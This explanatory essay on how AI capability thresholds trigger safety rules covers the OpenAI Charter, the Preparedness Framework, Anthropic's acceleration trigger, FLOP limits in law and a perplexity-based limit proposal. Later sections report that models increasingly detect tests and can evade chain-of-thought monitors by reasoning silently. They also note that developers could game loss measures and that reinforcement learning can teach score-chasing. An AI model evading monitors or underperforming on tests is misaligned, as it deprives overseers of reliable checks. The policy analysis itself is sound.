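Someone has to decide what counts as AGI before a rule can take effect on its arrival, and forecasts of AGI have the same difficulty. A rule can avoid that question by taking effect when a system can break into well-defended computers, for example, though whoever writes it still has to define that ability and find a way to test it.

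### A pledge that depends on AGI

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains a rule of the first kind. OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The aim is to avoid a late race in which nobody has time for safety precautions. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which defends nonprofit control of OpenAI, quotes Greg Brockman as saying in a similar spirit that the company's goal "isn't to be the ones to build it".

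The Charter leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements. Its one example of a trigger is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would have to define success, estimate a rival's chances without seeing most of its research, and decide whether the rival cared enough about safety. Two directors who agree about everything the rival has built could still put its chances at 60% and 40% because they define AGI differently, and the pledge would apply only on the first estimate.

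Nobody outside OpenAI has a clear right to demand a decision, whereas Microsoft had a contract when it argued over the AGI clause. It is also unclear whether the pledge can still apply. It stands unless Brockman is right that OpenAI has already created AGI, in which case no rival can now come close to it first.

### A trigger for one ability

OpenAI can apply its Preparedness Framework, its process for handling dangerous capabilities, without deciding whether a system is AGI. The framework covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability levels for each. A system at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier to follow, and must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A system at the Critical level could open up new routes to severe harm, and must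 also have safeguards during development.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches the 2025 framework's Critical level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. People can still disagree about what counts as "many" or "well-defended", but much less than about "most economically valuable work", and testers can start by checking which systems the model breaks into.

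On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

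OpenAI took 25 days to go from a suspicion to a verdict on the model's cyber capability. Brockman's claim that the same model might be AGI was still unsettled months later, because it came with no written test. A weakness of the cyber verdict is that OpenAI reached it alone. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and the company's leadership decides. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announces the change and judges that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The safeguards required at a threshold can therefore weaken even if the threshold itself doesn't change.

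### A doubling in the pace of research

Anthropic's trigger for AI research itself is based on whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress, which the company calls "dramatic acceleration". Applying this test requires evidence of the doubling, its duration and its cause.

METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 investigating this at Anthropic, with access to confidential research, staff interviews and data on unreleased models. The company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser*, a news report in German. METR thought AI might account for 80% of the acceleration but called that share uncertain. It was confident that a faster build-up of training compute did not explain the acceleration.

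On these figures, AI alone would have made progress 1.72 times as fast, slightly short of a doubling. The total increase over the old pace is 0.9, and AI's 80% of that is 0.72. But METR's range for the total speed-up is wide, roughly 1.3 to 3 according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. At the same 80% share, the speed-up from AI alone could be anywhere from 1.24 to 2.6.

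Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report together with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed its threshold. She could be right even if the best estimate is 1.72, because that multiple depends on the period chosen for comparison. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, and the multiple would be larger if measured against a slower period.

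The shape of the trend also matters, because a one-time jump is not a sustained speed-up. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Outsiders can't settle this because the published report omits some key findings. Still, the disagreement is about the size of a number, and another year of data should narrow it.

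### Acting on a 10% chance

OpenAI restricted work on Astra before it knew whether the model was Critical. In May 2025, Anthropic had similarly put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. Precautions often should not wait for the proof that science usually requires.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has crossed a dangerous threshold. If it has and nobody guards against it, the loss is 100. A safeguard that prevents the loss costs 5. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is 10% of 100, or 10, so paying 5 is worthwhile even though the system is probably harmless. More generally, the safeguard is worth having if

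p × L > C

where p is the chance that the system has crossed the threshold, L is the loss that the safeguard would prevent and C is its cost. With these figures, anyone who puts the chance above 5% should act. Two people who put it at 10% and 60% can support the same precaution, which is a large advantage over a rule that needs them to agree on a verdict.

Most of the alarms in this example are false. Of 1,000 such systems, 900 have not crossed the threshold, and guarding them costs 4,500 and prevents no losses. Guarding all 1,000 costs 5,000, while guarding none leads to losses of 10,000.

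Waiting for proof can be better if the proof usually comes in time. Suppose it arrives before any harm in 80 of the 100 dangerous cases. Safeguards for those 80 cost 400, and the other 20 cause losses of 2,000. The total is 2,400, less than half the cost of guarding everything. If proof comes in time in only 40 cases, the total rises to 6,200 and acting early is cheaper. The case for acting early is therefore strongest when testers have little warning.

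False alarms can also do harm beyond the cost of the safeguard itself. A model that can attack computers can help defenders find the same weaknesses, so holding it back leaves some of them unrepaired. If those unrepaired weaknesses raised the cost of the precaution from 5 to 12, it would no longer be worthwhile at a 10% chance. Staff may stop taking alarms seriously if many are false, and a company that pauses alone may lose customers to one that does not. OpenAI says that its pause of September 2026 came "at a real competitive cost".

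Making the precaution temporary can reduce these costs. If a reliable test costs 1, testers can keep the precaution in place while they run it, then incur the full cost of 5 only for the one system in ten that turns out to be dangerous. The average cost is then about 1.5, plus the cost of the short delay. OpenAI's handling of Astra in August followed this pattern.

The formula's weakness is that anyone can justify almost any precaution by naming a large enough loss. If L is a million, any chance above 0.0005% justifies the precaution. The Preparedness Framework limits this by requiring that a risk be plausible and measurable before OpenAI tracks it as a priority. This excludes dangers for which nobody can offer evidence, though it doesn't set a value for L.

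### Counting computation

Two laws initially classify AI models by how much computation was used to train them, without requiring tests. This computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU threshold.

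A developer can estimate the figure before training begins. For a standard language model, it is roughly

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

where the parameters are the model's weights. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold. Doubling the number of parameters puts it well over. An inspector could check the claim against the number of chips the developer used and how long they ran, and nobody would have to argue about elicitation or contaminated questions.

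Crossing either threshold mostly triggers duties to examine the model more closely, so the thresholds can be crude. Under the AI Act, the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer may also argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that is. SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish safety information about them and report critical incidents, with further duties for companies whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

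The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California's SB 53 may now be too crude. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less computation than this to train, and many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. If his figures count computation as SB 53 does, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, most of those models were not frontier models under the law. Anthropic would still be covered if it had trained at least one larger model.

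As training methods improve, the computation needed to train a model to a given ability keeps falling. If it falls by a factor of three a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take about a ninth of that in two years, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ FLOP will no longer cover it. A legislature could lower the threshold regularly, but it would need some other measure of ability to know by how much.

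### What perplexity measures

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that AI developers should compare their models by how well they predict text or code, and agree on limits based partly on that measure.

The measure is the loss that developers reduce in the first stage of training, known as pretraining. It is also called cross-entropy, and it is the average of −log p, where p is the model's probability for each actual token. Perplexity turns the average back into an ordinary number:

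perplexity = bᴸ

L is the cross-entropy and b is the base of the logarithm. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

A model that predicts a text better can compress it into a smaller file. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that, if the reader has the same model, storing a token to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of one in four therefore takes two bits, and one with a probability close to one takes almost none.

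OpenAI measured 13 of its models on a fixed set of files from its own codebase, and had kept those files out of the models' training. The published figures are logarithms of perplexity, which are the same as cross-entropy.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity, natural logarithm | Perplexity, base 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 1.88 |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 1.69 |
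| Range in which OpenAI expects new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 1.60 to 1.62 |

The third column is probably the right one, since machine learning usually uses the natural logarithm. But Greene uses base 2, and so did OpenAI when it plotted GPT-4's loss in bits in its 2023 technical report. The proportions are the same in either base. If two models divide text into the same tokens, one with a loss of 0.76 can store the text in 23% less space than one with a loss of 0.99.

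Pachocki defends the measure by pointing to the large changes in ability that came with this seemingly small improvement over four years. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could use chain-of-thought reasoning productively. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. After it switched to a model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began arriving one after another in a single Slack thread.

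Pachocki acknowledges that nobody had predicted these abilities would appear at those levels. OpenAI expects more to appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Developers can therefore use loss to tell when new abilities are likely, but not which ones to test for. A limit based on loss could still take effect before developers knew what the new abilities were.

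### Why OpenAI wants a limit now

Pachocki expects AI to help find better training methods, perhaps leading to many fundamental advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027". He doubts that monitoring will improve as quickly, and expects current checks on model behaviour to become less reliable as models get better at detecting tests.

The recent trend adds some urgency. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

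The break may have a fairly ordinary cause. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another LessWrong series, points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining, and that Brockman described the model that appeared around the break as the result of two years of research. A company that fixes an old problem and applies its accumulated improvements all at once would produce a steep drop without any help from AI. OpenAI likewise attributes the change mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. If this explanation is right, the steep line may not continue.

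Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI trends, worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little test data. He also mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

A different tokenizer can change the average loss per token even when a model predicts equally well. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens and a model's average loss on it is 0.91, for a total of 910. A new tokenizer divides the same file into 900 longer tokens. A model that predicts the whole file just as well still has a total loss of 910, but its average is 1.01, which looks worse than GPT-3.5's figure. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove this problem.

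### What a limit on loss would miss

Pachocki lists several weaknesses himself. Companies use different training data and different test files, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and it does not reflect improvements made after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity.

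Pachocki also concedes that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Part of any text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer gives a file. A model that goes from 0.70 to 0.68 has removed a fifth of its avoidable error if the lowest possible score is 0.60, but only a twentieth if it is 0.30. Equal drops in score may therefore mean very different gains in ability, and he expects smaller drops to bring larger gains as models approach the limit.

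PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind say a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate, while Microsoft's head of AI says scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable. A shared set of test files would help make scores comparable, but it would have to stay secret, and a company that had trained on similar material would still do better on it than an equally able rival.

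The most detailed criticism came from Anthropic on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes OpenAI's disclosure and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He considers loss an excellent research tool, but not a sufficient basis for a limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning. IT之家 gives his comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks:

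| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was 12 points ahead on the index. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.

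This is strong evidence against using loss alone. However, Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and loss has an advantage over the index. Developers can measure loss during pretraining, and can often predict its final value from much smaller models, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, so they could stop before crossing a limit. The index can be scored only on a finished model, which may already have the dangerous ability. It would make sense to use both, with loss as an early warning and tests of the finished model as a check.

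Developers could manipulate either measure. A test score is often only a lower bound on a model's ability, and a limit would give developers a reason to keep scores low, whereas a leaderboard rewards high ones. For example, a company could leave code like the test files out of pretraining and add it at a later stage. The measured loss would then be too high, making the model look weaker than it is.

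Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, and that flawed practice tasks can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, its smaller model Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and its larger model Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Limiting the size of base models might therefore make behaviour worse. The comparison is only suggestive because, as Kaplan cautions, models are increasingly aware of being tested.

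He would rather combine several measures, including benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. He also suggests a delay before a company uses a new model internally to build its successor. This is the most practical of his suggestions because it doesn't require measuring intelligence, though someone would have to define when work on a successor begins.

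### The first limit, the verifier and the sanction

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, a post on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) that extends Pachocki's proposal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports its two principles. The first is that limits on how far AI may exceed people can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that developers should have to show they have enough safeguards before they pass each threshold. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to say the same.

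They call perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ", but their limits are relative to people, and perplexity is a poor scale for that comparison. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models, which could do very little else as well as a person. Perplexity can therefore be used to rank models against each other, but not to measure how far they exceed human intelligence.

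The post gives no value for the first limit. It says the limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. If OpenAI's expectation about new abilities is right, 0.70 would be an obvious candidate. But that number applies to OpenAI's private files, so other companies could not adopt it without a common test.

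A limit of this kind also needs a second threshold, for the safety work that would let developers exceed it. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. These monitors may be becoming less useful. Kaplan agrees that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes when told to. He still thinks developers can catch specific misconduct, such as tampering with a test, if they strengthen separate monitoring models as the main models grow.

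No one could yet check whether a model meets the milestone of "a successor". Developers might instead hide 1,000 known acts of sabotage in a model's ordinary work and require a monitor to find 990 of them with few false alarms. This test would be imperfect because a model's own sabotage might not resemble the planted examples, but different laboratories could run it and compare results.

Neither proposal specifies who would verify that companies obey the limits. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) makes this point about Pachocki's milestone, and Constantin makes it about the later post. A company that reports its own loss could make a model look less capable by testing an early version or choosing test files on which the model does badly. A verifier would need access to the model during training, and companies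 guard that access closely.

Altman and Brockman had been more specific about this in 2023, in a post with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. They suggested that an international authority should inspect and audit any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power, though they didn't say where that threshold was either. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes their warning against applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar".

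The proposal still lacks a penalty for breaking the rules. OpenAI argues for shared rules so that cautious laboratories do not fall behind, but such rules protect them only if breaking them carries a penalty. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found that no other developer had agreed to Pachocki's plan when it appeared. Kaplan offered in reply to work on shared measures but did not accept a limit on loss. Altman links the proposal to the White House accord that AI companies signed in September, but that accord is voluntary.

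The laws based on computation are better equipped in this respect, though computation is a weaker measure of ability. The AI Act sets a numerical threshold, gives an office at the European Commission the power to demand information, and allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In California, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. If a legislature came to trust some combination of loss and capability tests, it could replace the FLOP count with that combination and keep the same enforcement.
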